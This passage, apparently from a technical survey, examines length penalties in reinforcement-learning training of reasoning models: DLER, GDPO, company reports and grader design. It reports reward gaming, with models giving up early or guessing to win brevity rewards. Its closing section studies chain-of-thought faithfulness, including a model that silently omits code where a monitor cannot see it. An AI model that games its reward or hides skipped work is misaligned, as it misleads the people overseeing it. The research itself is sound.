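Raising the limit doesn't help a developer who wants short responses. In October 2025, Nvidia researchers published *DLER* (Doing Length pEnalty Right), which keeps a tight limit and changes the rest of the training instead. They trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per problem and a limit of 4,000 tokens. Before this training, the larger model averaged 13,241 tokens per response on AIME 2024, so the limit cut off many responses at first.

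The recipe has four ingredients.

**Plain truncation.** A response earns 1 point for a right answer within the limit and 0 otherwise. There is no other length term.

As in *TRiMS*, the algorithm uses batch-wise normalisation, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. With ordinary GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME kept falling as its responses got shorter. With batch-wise normalisation, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3 points higher than with ordinary GRPO at a similar length, though still below where it had started.

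The researchers attribute this to variance. They measured an average variance in the advantages of 0.29 with a 16,000-token limit and 0.40 with a 4,000-token limit, and they argue that higher variance biases GRPO's advantages. The argument is weak. A 0-or-1 reward cannot have a variance of 0.40, so the figures must measure something else. They also assume in the appendix's proof that dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect when rewards are more spread out, but the effect is smaller.

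A simpler explanation is that batch-wise normalisation softens the penalty for slightly exceeding the token limit. If a sound response runs slightly over and the other 15 responses finish with the right answer, it gets a large negative advantage, which batch-wise normalisation can roughly halve.

**Looser clipping.** GRPO uses clipping to limit how far one update can change a token's probability, usually to a rise or fall of 20%. *DAPO* notes that this mostly restricts unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while for one at 0.9 the cap is above 1 and has no effect. The Nvidia researchers found that clipping affected only about 1% of tokens, but that many of these were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. *DAPO* raises the upper limit from 20% to 28%, which stopped the model's choice of words from becoming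 steadily more predictable.

**Discarding uniform groups.** Early in training, all 16 responses scored zero on nearly half of the problems, mostly because every response ran over the limit. Later, all 16 got full scores on nearly 40% of the problems. The software discards both kinds of group and samples new problems until the batch is full. With this step, responses shortened quickly and then lengthened again, instead of settling at about half the limit as they did without it.

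When all 16 responses in a group get full scores, every advantage is zero, so these groups can't directly cause the overfitting to very short responses that the researchers attribute to them. A more likely problem is that they waste space in the batch. If half the groups in a batch of 512 problems have uniform scores, the update depends on the other 256. The zeros also lower the batch's standard deviation. If all the other groups are evenly split between right and wrong answers, it falls from 0.5 to 0.35, which makes their advantages 41% larger, so the model takes larger steps based on fewer problems.

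Looser clipping and discarding uniform groups together brought the 7-billion-parameter model back to its original accuracy on AIME. Their separate effects on accuracy are hard to isolate, because the published accuracy curves show both changes added at once. The table compares the finished models with the originals, with average token counts in brackets.

| Test | 1.5B before | 1.5B with DLER | 7B before | 7B with DLER |
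|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 84.3% (5,500) | 87.0% (1,652) | 93.6% (3,999) | 94.2% (1,634) |
| AIME 2024 | 29.8% (16,916) | 34.4% (3,551) | 55.4% (13,241) | 55.6% (3,230) |
| AMC | 62.0% (10,967) | 70.5% (2,537) | 82.9% (7,461) | 84.4% (2,512) |
| Minerva | 38.4% (7,494) | 43.6% (2,029) | 49.8% (5,199) | 53.9% (2,058) |
| OlympiadBench | 44.1% (11,620) | 48.3% (2,563) | 58.2% (8,837) | 60.5% (2,592) |

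The researchers put the reduction in length at over 70%. Averaged over the five tests, it was 77% for the smaller model and 69% for the larger one, and accuracy rose on every test. Some of that rise probably came from the extra training. There is no comparison run with the same problems and a generous limit, so the table does not show how the short limit affected accuracy.

In the same study, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 83.3% of the AIME problems at least once in 16 attempts, while the DLER model solved only 75.2%. With four attempts, the figures were 77.8% and 66.7%. The DLER model needed 256 attempts to reach 83.3%, which suggests that it had become more reliable on some problems but less likely to solve others.

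The 256 attempts still took less time than the original model's 16, at 85 seconds per problem compared with 221, because the responses are short and a computer can generate many at once. But the user then needs a way to pick the right answer out of 256.

Another version halves the limit to 2,000 tokens for problems the model solves at least half the time. After another 150 steps, the smaller model's average response fell from 2,466 to 2,106 tokens with accuracy almost unchanged. The larger model's average fell from 2,405 to 2,167, but its AIME accuracy dropped from 55.6% to 53.9%.

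### Is the optimiser to blame?

The Nvidia researchers argue from these results that earlier models trained with truncation lost accuracy because of shortcomings in the optimiser (the algorithm that turns rewards into updates), and that the shape of the length penalty matters much less.

The main evidence comes from using the recipe with three other length rewards. Each gave a different balance between accuracy and length, but none gave both higher accuracy and shorter responses than the rest. Plain truncation did about as well as the more complex formulas and used less compute, because the software could stop each response at the limit.

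Zhao and colleagues provide independent support, using the same truncation reward with a limit of 3,500 tokens but without the group mean, the standard deviation or the wrong answers. The model trains only on its own right answers that finished within the limit, and generates new ones as training continues. Average accuracy over five tests rose from 59.0% to 59.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and fell from 73.3% to 72.8% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Responses became 79% and 70% shorter, respectively.

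ThinkPrune, an earlier method that also uses a truncation reward, did worse than Zhao and colleagues' method in their comparison. Its 7-billion-parameter model averaged 69.7% with 4,188 tokens, while theirs averaged 72.8% with 2,454. They suggest that group normalisation penalises sound answers that run slightly over the limit, whereas their method ignores those answers.

One of their tests is particularly good evidence that the optimiser matters. They kept the reward the same and changed only how the loss averages over tokens. When they divided each response's contribution by its own length, training collapsed after about 250 steps, and response length and accuracy both fell to near zero. When they divided by the length of the longest response in the batch, training remained stable. The first method favours the shortest correct answers, as the original GRPO loss does.

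Other results, including one from *DLER* itself, show that the optimiser is not the whole explanation. When the researchers applied the recipe to a stronger 8-billion-parameter model with a limit of 6,000 tokens, its responses became 54% shorter, but its AIME accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They attribute the drop to the public training problems being too easy for such a model. They recovered the lost accuracy by taking only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaling them down to 70%, and adding them to the original model, though this made responses somewhat longer.

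The GDPO study is the more serious difficulty. Liu and colleagues, largely the same researchers, published it three months later. They used the same training problems, group size and looser clipping, and again discarded uniform groups. GDPO also normalises over the batch. The main changes to the reward were to add a separate point for staying within 4,000 tokens, whether or not the answer was right, and to raise the hard limit to 8,000. The models still learned the length reward first and lost accuracy on AIME, as described earlier.

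With the same optimiser, accuracy rose when only right answers could earn the length point, so the design of the reward clearly mattered.

The two studies are compatible if the claim in *DLER* applies only to length rewards that depend on correctness. Plain truncation gives no reward to a short wrong answer, and Liu and colleagues list both *DLER* and Laser, one of the other rewards *DLER* tested, as methods that make the length reward depend on correctness. For such rewards, the exact shape may matter little once the optimiser works well. The later study shows that it matters a good deal whether a wrong answer can get any reward for being short.

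### Which groups the filter discards

Discarding groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect could have protected the GDPO runs, because length alone determines the update in these groups. But the filter removes them only if it is applied to correctness rather than total reward, because differences in length make the total rewards within a group differ.

*DAPO* filters groups by correctness, keeping only those with at least one right answer and at least one that is not. This matters because its sloping length penalty can make rewards differ even when every answer is right. Suppose all 16 responses are right, 15 of them finish before the buffer, and one runs 410 tokens into it. That response loses only 0.1 points, but GRPO gives it an advantage of −3.9, the same as a single wrong answer would get among 15 right ones. The correctness filter discards this group, whereas a filter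 on total reward would keep it.

The next table applies both filters to the rewards in the GDPO study, where a response earns one point for a right answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens.

| Group | Filter on correctness | Filter on total reward |
|---|---|---|
| All right, some over 4,000 tokens | Discards | Keeps |
| All wrong, some over 4,000 tokens | Discards | Keeps |
| Right answers all over 4,000 tokens, wrong answers all within | Keeps | Discards |
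| Right and wrong answers, all within 4,000 tokens | Keeps | Keeps |

The third row is the most awkward case because every response earns one point in total. A filter on total reward therefore removes the group, even though it could have taught the model that its longer attempts are the ones that succeed.

In the published settings for both Nvidia studies, the filter checks a quantity called "seq_reward", which suggests the total reward. This causes no trouble in *DLER*, where the total is 1 for a right answer in time and 0 otherwise. In the GDPO study the total includes the length point, so the filter probably kept the groups in the first two rows. That may partly explain why length came first. Making the length point depend on correctness would have fixed the second row but not the first, since all-wrong groups would then score zero throughout. Liu and colleagues did not test a filter on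 correctness, so its effect in their setup is unknown.

Papers often describe the filter imprecisely on this point. *LSPO* (Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2025) describes it in the text as removing problems with uniform accuracy, but in the algorithm as removing problems with zero variance. The runs also use DAPO's sloping penalty, so the two descriptions agree only if "variance" means variance in correctness. *LSPO* then adds a length filter, which keeps the problems with the shortest and longest average responses and drops the most extreme 5%. This raised average accuracy by 0.7 to 2.4 points. The added filter uses length only to choose which problems the model trains on, so it doesn't reward any response for being short.

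*ReToolSQL*, by contrast, adds several smaller terms to the reward for the query's result, partly so that groups whose results are all right or all wrong still produce an update. This gives the model more to learn from, but in those groups the smaller terms, including the length penalty, determine which responses training favours.

If 60% of problems give uniform groups, discarding those groups means the software has to sample two and a half times as many problems to fill a batch. *DAPO* reports that this hardly changed the total training time, because the longest responses take up most of the generation time and the model needed fewer steps. Like the cap in *SmartThinker*, the filter also stops the model from learning to be brief on problems it always solves.

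With a tight limit, even a filter on correctness misses some groups in which only length differs. If 12 responses finish with the right answer and four equally sound ones are cut off at the limit, the four count as wrong, so the group counts as mixed. Training then favours the shorter responses just as it would under a length penalty. Identifying such groups would require letting the long responses finish, which would use the computing time that the limit saves.

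## Length terms in use and how to check them

Most of the experiments described so far used small models and public mathematics problems. Several companies also report training their released models with a length term. They usually explain its purpose but rarely publish all the settings.

### Released models

In December 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2 and a stronger version, V3.2-Speciale. It trained V3.2 on reasoning and agent tasks with a length penalty and rewards for the outcome and for keeping to one language. It weakened the length penalty for Speciale. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) presented V3.2 as the balanced model for everyday use and noted that Speciale needs more tokens. The table shows accuracy on tests of mathematics (the first three), programming, science and expert knowledge, with average output tokens in brackets.

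| Test | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1% (16,000) | 96.0% (23,000) |
| HMMT February 2025 | 92.5% (19,000) | 99.2% (27,000) |
| IMOAnswerBench | 78.3% (27,000) | 84.5% (45,000) |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3% (16,000) | 88.7% (27,000) |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4% (7,000) | 85.7% (16,000) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1% (21,000) | 30.6% (35,000) |

Speciale scored about 3 to 7 points higher than V3.2 and used 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tokens. DeepSeek says the length constraint limited V3.2's performance, a tradeoff the company accepted to reduce cost and delay. The table may overstate the penalty's effect, because DeepSeek also trained Speciale on reasoning data alone and added data and rewards for mathematical proofs.

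DeepSeek's version of GRPO subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so it does not magnify a small length term when every answer in a group is correct. It still divides each response's loss by the response's length, which favours short correct answers even without a length penalty.

For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI used a token budget that varies by type of task instead of the formula it had published for Kimi k1.5 (*Kimi K2 Technical Report*, 2025). The software cuts off and penalizes any response that exceeds its budget. Moonshot argues that longer responses often do not justify their cost outside reasoning tasks. It reports much better token efficiency but gives no figures for the budget's effect.

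The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a drawback of such budgets, which it calls length overfitting. Models trained under rigid budgets kept their reasoning short on complex problems even when they were allowed more tokens. Moonshot's remedy, Toggle, switches between two rewards every few training iterations. One is the ordinary correctness reward. The other gives no reward for a right answer that exceeds the problem's budget, but it enforces the budget only when the model's accuracy on that problem has reached a set threshold. The budget is a percentile of the lengths of the model's right answers, measured once at the start of training.

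Suppose six of eight responses are right and two of those exceed the budget. If the algorithm subtracts the group mean, as Kimi K2's does, the two long right answers have an advantage of −0.5 in the budget phase and +0.25 in the ordinary phase. Wrong answers have −0.5 and −0.75, respectively. Long right answers are therefore discouraged overall, but less than wrong ones. Because the budget is fixed, the model cannot tighten it by finding shorter answers, as it could with Bian and colleagues' reward.

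Moonshot tested Toggle on an earlier model, K2 Thinking. The model's output became 25% to 30% shorter on average with a negligible effect on performance, and the model repeated its checks much less often. After training on mathematics and programming alone, it also used fewer tokens on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, but its scores on them were slightly lower.

The French company Mistral wanted responses to grow. Its report *Magistral* (2025) uses DAPO's sloping penalty to signal that the token limit is near, but caps it at 0.1 points, while a right answer earns 0.9 points more than a wrong one in the same format. Whenever length seemed about to level off, the developers raised the point at which the penalty starts, from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then to 32,000. This took more memory, so they had to reduce the batch size twice.

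They also made small changes to the weights of a 24-billion-parameter model and compared the resulting versions. Among versions whose outputs averaged 1,500 to 8,000 tokens, the reward without the length penalty rose with the logarithm of length, so going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens gained about as much as going from 4,000 to 8,000. The versions may have differed in more than length, so this does not show that the extra tokens caused the gain.

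Mistral tried dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, dividing them by a larger batch's standard deviation, and leaving them undivided. It found no significant difference in accuracy or in how much response length grew. Arora and Zanette found the division harmful. The results may differ because Magistral's penalty is zero for any response that stays well below the length limit, so few groups would have had rewards that differed only because of length.

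Nvidia used a length term in another stage of training, where a second model judges replies to general requests. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that responses quickly grew longer at this stage, mostly in the reasoning, which the judge did not score. The developers added a bonus that favors shorter text and averages zero over the group. They calculated it separately for the reasoning and the answer. The response with the shortest reasoning can earn an extra bonus, and so can the one with the shortest answer.

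*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports that Nvidia sets all the weights to 0.5 and allows an extra bonus only for responses whose quality score reaches the group's 80th percentile. The basic bonus has no such condition, so short, poor responses also benefit from it.

The right length term also depends on the task. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five training runs on a later Nvidia model, two of which had no length term. In one of the others, a response at or below its group's mean reward starts to lose reward after 32,768 tokens and loses the full 0.25 points at 49,152. This penalises long failures but not long successes. It also gives the model no reason to give up early, since a failure at 500 tokens scores the same as one at 30,000. However, if every response in a group has the same score, all of them are at the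 mean, so long correct answers lose reward too.

One training run on tool use subtracts up to 0.1 from the advantage when the model reasons for more than 6,144 tokens in one turn. Because this penalty applies to the advantage instead of the reward, dividing by the standard deviation cannot enlarge it.

### Combining correctness and brevity in a grader

A developer who fine-tunes a model for a particular task can write a grader, a program that returns a score for each response. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let b measure brevity, from 1 for a response of almost no tokens to 0 for one at the maximum length. The table compares three graders:

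- a weighted sum, 0.7c + 0.3b
- a plain product, c × b
- a product with a floor, c × (0.7 + 0.3b).

| Response | Weighted sum | Plain product | Product with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, minimal length | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right, full length | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong, minimal length | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, full length | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the plain product, a right answer at full length gets no more reward than a wrong one, so it is a poor choice for problems that need long reasoning. A floor on the length factor fixes this. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* writes Arora and Zanette's reward in the same form, as correctness multiplied by a factor that never falls below 1 − α.

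A right answer of any given length gets the same score from the weighted sum as from the product with a floor. The only difference is that the sum also rewards wrong answers for being short. The product therefore applies its length term only to correct answers, like the conditional reward that Liu and colleagues tested with GDPO.

The next table shows how this affects the choice between reasoning at full length and answering immediately. The probabilities of a correct answer are invented for illustration.

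| Problem | Chance of being right, full length / at once | Expected weighted sum, full length / at once | Expected product with a floor, full length / at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 30% / 0% | 0.21 / 0.30 | 0.21 / 0 |
| Moderate | 80% / 20% | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.56 / 0.20 |
| Easy | 95% / 70% | 0.67 / 0.79 | 0.67 / 0.70 |

With the sum, the model earns more by giving up on the hard problem, even though a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one. Full-length reasoning has to raise the chance of success by at least 43 percentage points to offset the reward lost to length. With the product, giving up on the hard problem earns nothing. But the model still earns more by answering the easy problem at once, even though its accuracy drops by 25 points, so the product does not remove the incentive to rush.

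Partial credit weakens the product's protection, because a short response can then outscore a better long one. A minimal-length response given half marks for quality (c = 0.5) scores 0.5, while a full-length response with c = 0.7 scores 0.49. A developer who grades essays or reports this way could restrict the brevity reward to responses above a quality threshold, as Nvidia did with its extra bonuses.

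*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the incentive to give up in a system where one model controls another's reasoning. With a simple penalty for exceeding the token budget, the controller could avoid the penalty by stopping on questions it had not solved. The researchers instead reduce the reward for a wrong answer both when it exceeds the budget and when it leaves much of the budget unused. This discourages giving up, but it can also reward padding, because a wrong answer earns more as its length approaches the budget.

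If the training software divides scores by the group's standard deviation, the brevity weight cancels out in groups where every answer is right. With the weighted sum, it also cancels out in groups where every answer is wrong. The developer therefore needs to know how the software normalises scores before choosing a weight.

### Signs that length is steering the training

Total reward can rise while the model becomes less accurate. With the weighted sum above, if accuracy falls from 60% to 50% while average brevity rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the average score rises from 0.54 to 0.62. A plot of the total would hide the drop in accuracy, but separate plots of correctness and brevity would show it.

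*LACONIC* (2026), for example, plots accuracy, length and penalty weight separately for token budgets from 1,000 to 2,000. Its method adjusts the weight during training to keep the average response near the budget. Separate plots matter more when the weight changes, because total reward can then change even if the model's responses do not.

Truncation has no separate length term to plot, so a developer can instead plot the share of responses that finish before the cutoff. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), which introduced the Laser family of rewards, treats truncation as a length reward with the correctness term set to zero.

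Average accuracy can also hide losses on hard problems. Li, Lou and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter DLER model on four sets of mathematics problems. On the two sets where the original DeepSeek model scored lowest, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 49.5% and from 39.4% to 35.6%. On the other two, it rose from 89.8% to 91.4% and from 92.1% to 93.2%. The average over all four fell by only one point. These results are less favourable than those in the DLER paper, which showed no loss on AIME 2024. Lee and colleagues break down their ACOER results by difficulty and also find the largest loss at the hardest level.

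Average length is also ambiguous. Suppose right answers average 3,000 tokens and wrong ones 9,000. If accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, the overall average falls from 6,000 tokens to 4,800, even if neither kind of answer has become shorter. But if wrong answers shrink to 1,000 tokens while accuracy stays at 50%, the average falls to 2,000, and the model is probably stopping too early. Measuring right and wrong answers separately distinguishes the two cases. The comparison should use the same problems, so that difficulty does not distort the result.

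### Testing at several token budgets

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, argue for two of these measurements: the lengths of right and wrong answers during training, and accuracy at token budgets of 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000. The researchers, from Tencent and the University of Hong Kong, used about 200,000 GPU hours. In their main experiments, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model using GRPO with eight responses per problem, and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems and one set of programming problems. They report that the findings also held for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters.

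The first comparison covered truncation, the Kimi penalty and two versions of Laser. In the truncation runs, a correct response earned 1 point if it had at most 4,000 tokens, although responses could run to 16,000. With all four rewards, response length first fell quickly, from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000 in some runs, then levelled off while accuracy recovered or improved. A developer who stops training as soon as length levels off may therefore judge a reward too harshly.

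Which reward did best depended on the token budget. The model trained with the Kimi penalty did especially well with 2,000 tokens, because it had learned to finish in time, but badly with 32,000, because it did not use the extra room. Laser's accuracy at 32,000 tokens dropped at first and then recovered. A test at only one budget would have missed this difference, which resembles the length overfitting that Moonshot describes. The programming results were similar, although the models had trained only on mathematics.

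Next, the researchers split the training problems by how often the model solved them. Training on problems it solved more than half the time was stable and gave about the same accuracy on AIME 2025 as training on the full set. Training only on the harder problems made response length and accuracy fall sharply.

Wu and colleagues attribute that collapse to the length penalty on wrong answers, but they also suggest that right answers were too rare. The second cause is more likely, because the truncation reward they used gives every wrong answer zero at any length. If only one of eight responses earns a point, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +2.6. On a hard problem, a right answer under 4,000 tokens may often be a lucky guess, in which case training would strongly reinforce guessing.

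The finding also seems to conflict with *DLER*, which attributes a loss of accuracy in its 8-billion-parameter model to easy training problems. Both could be right, because a problem that is easy for a large model may be hard for a small one.

Another experiment shows what happens when training ignores some of the responses that earn no reward. Here "long" means over 4,000 tokens.

| Responses ignored | Result |
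|---|---|
| All wrong answers | After about 400 steps, length dropped steeply and the model stopped reasoning |
| Long right answers and short wrong ones | Similar to ignoring all wrong answers |
| All long responses | After about 200 steps, the model began to write long responses again, nearly all of them wrong |
| Long right answers | Higher accuracy than ignoring nothing, with longer responses |

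The first row is the clearest case of length displacing correctness. With no wrong answers in the comparison, scores differ only by length, so the model learns nothing about correctness. Zhao and colleagues also left out wrong answers, but their training didn't collapse. They left out long right answers too, so they never penalised a response for its length. The method in the third row resembles DAPO's overlong filtering and had the same side effect that other researchers found.

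A simpler change, stopping every response at 4,000 tokens during training, gave the best balance between accuracy and length. The correct answers that earned a reward were about as long as before, but the wrong ones were shorter. Wu and colleagues think this weakened the false association between short answers and correct ones. The result supports *DLER*'s use of plain truncation.

Using 24 responses per problem instead of eight also helped. Length fell faster and accuracy in mathematics ended higher, but the difference in programming was marginal.

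### Does shorter reasoning hide more?

Accuracy tests do not show whether the chain of thought still reveals how the model reached its answer. A model trained to be brief might leave out the real reason for a decision. Arora and Zanette found that their length penalty made models less likely to mention a hint that had influenced them.

Two researchers re-examined this in a two-week project in early 2026 and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model on about 2,400 mathematics problems with Arora and Zanette's correct-only penalty. They used eight responses per problem and did not divide by the standard deviation. They also tested the models from the original experiment.

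The test used 5,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects. The model answered each question once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. The researchers kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. They counted the reasoning as faithful if it gave the hint as a reason for the choice, as judged by another language model.

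By this measure, reasoning became more faithful as the penalty grew stronger and as training went on. Faithfulness increased roughly in proportion to how much the model's MATH-500 responses had shortened.

The definition of faithfulness explains the disagreement. Arora and Zanette searched the text for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so they also counted a model as faithful if it mentioned the hint and then claimed to ignore it. When they used that method on the original models, they largely reproduced the earlier result. Moving the hint to another part of the prompt also changed the rates considerably.

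Shorter responses alone did not account for the increase in faithfulness. The researchers calculated how faithful Qwen3-4B would have been if training had changed only the length of its responses. For the model trained with the strongest penalty, the change in length left about 59% of the increase unexplained. In a separate test, they asked each model whether the hint had influenced its answer. When their reasoning had mentioned the hint, the models trained with the penalty were more likely to admit its influence.

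The result held for several kinds of hint, but only in small models answering multiple-choice questions. The measure covers only questions where a model switched its answer, and training may change which questions those are. The researchers found no convincing explanation for the increase, which might not continue if responses became much shorter.

They also found that the penalty encouraged shortcuts. Qwen3-4B correctly counted the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens in 94 of 100 attempts before training and 84 of 100 afterwards. In half of its errors, it had checked whole paragraphs at a time instead of single words. The drop in accuracy could be partly due to chance, but telling the model to work step by step made it check single words again.

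In a programming task, the model had to move one function out of a block of code and return the complete result. After training with a stronger penalty, it moved the function correctly but often left out the unchanged code that followed. It did much better when the researchers reordered the code so that a later part also needed editing. A second model reading the chain of thought could not detect the decision to omit code, so a model can be more open about using a hint and still not reveal that it skipped part of the work.
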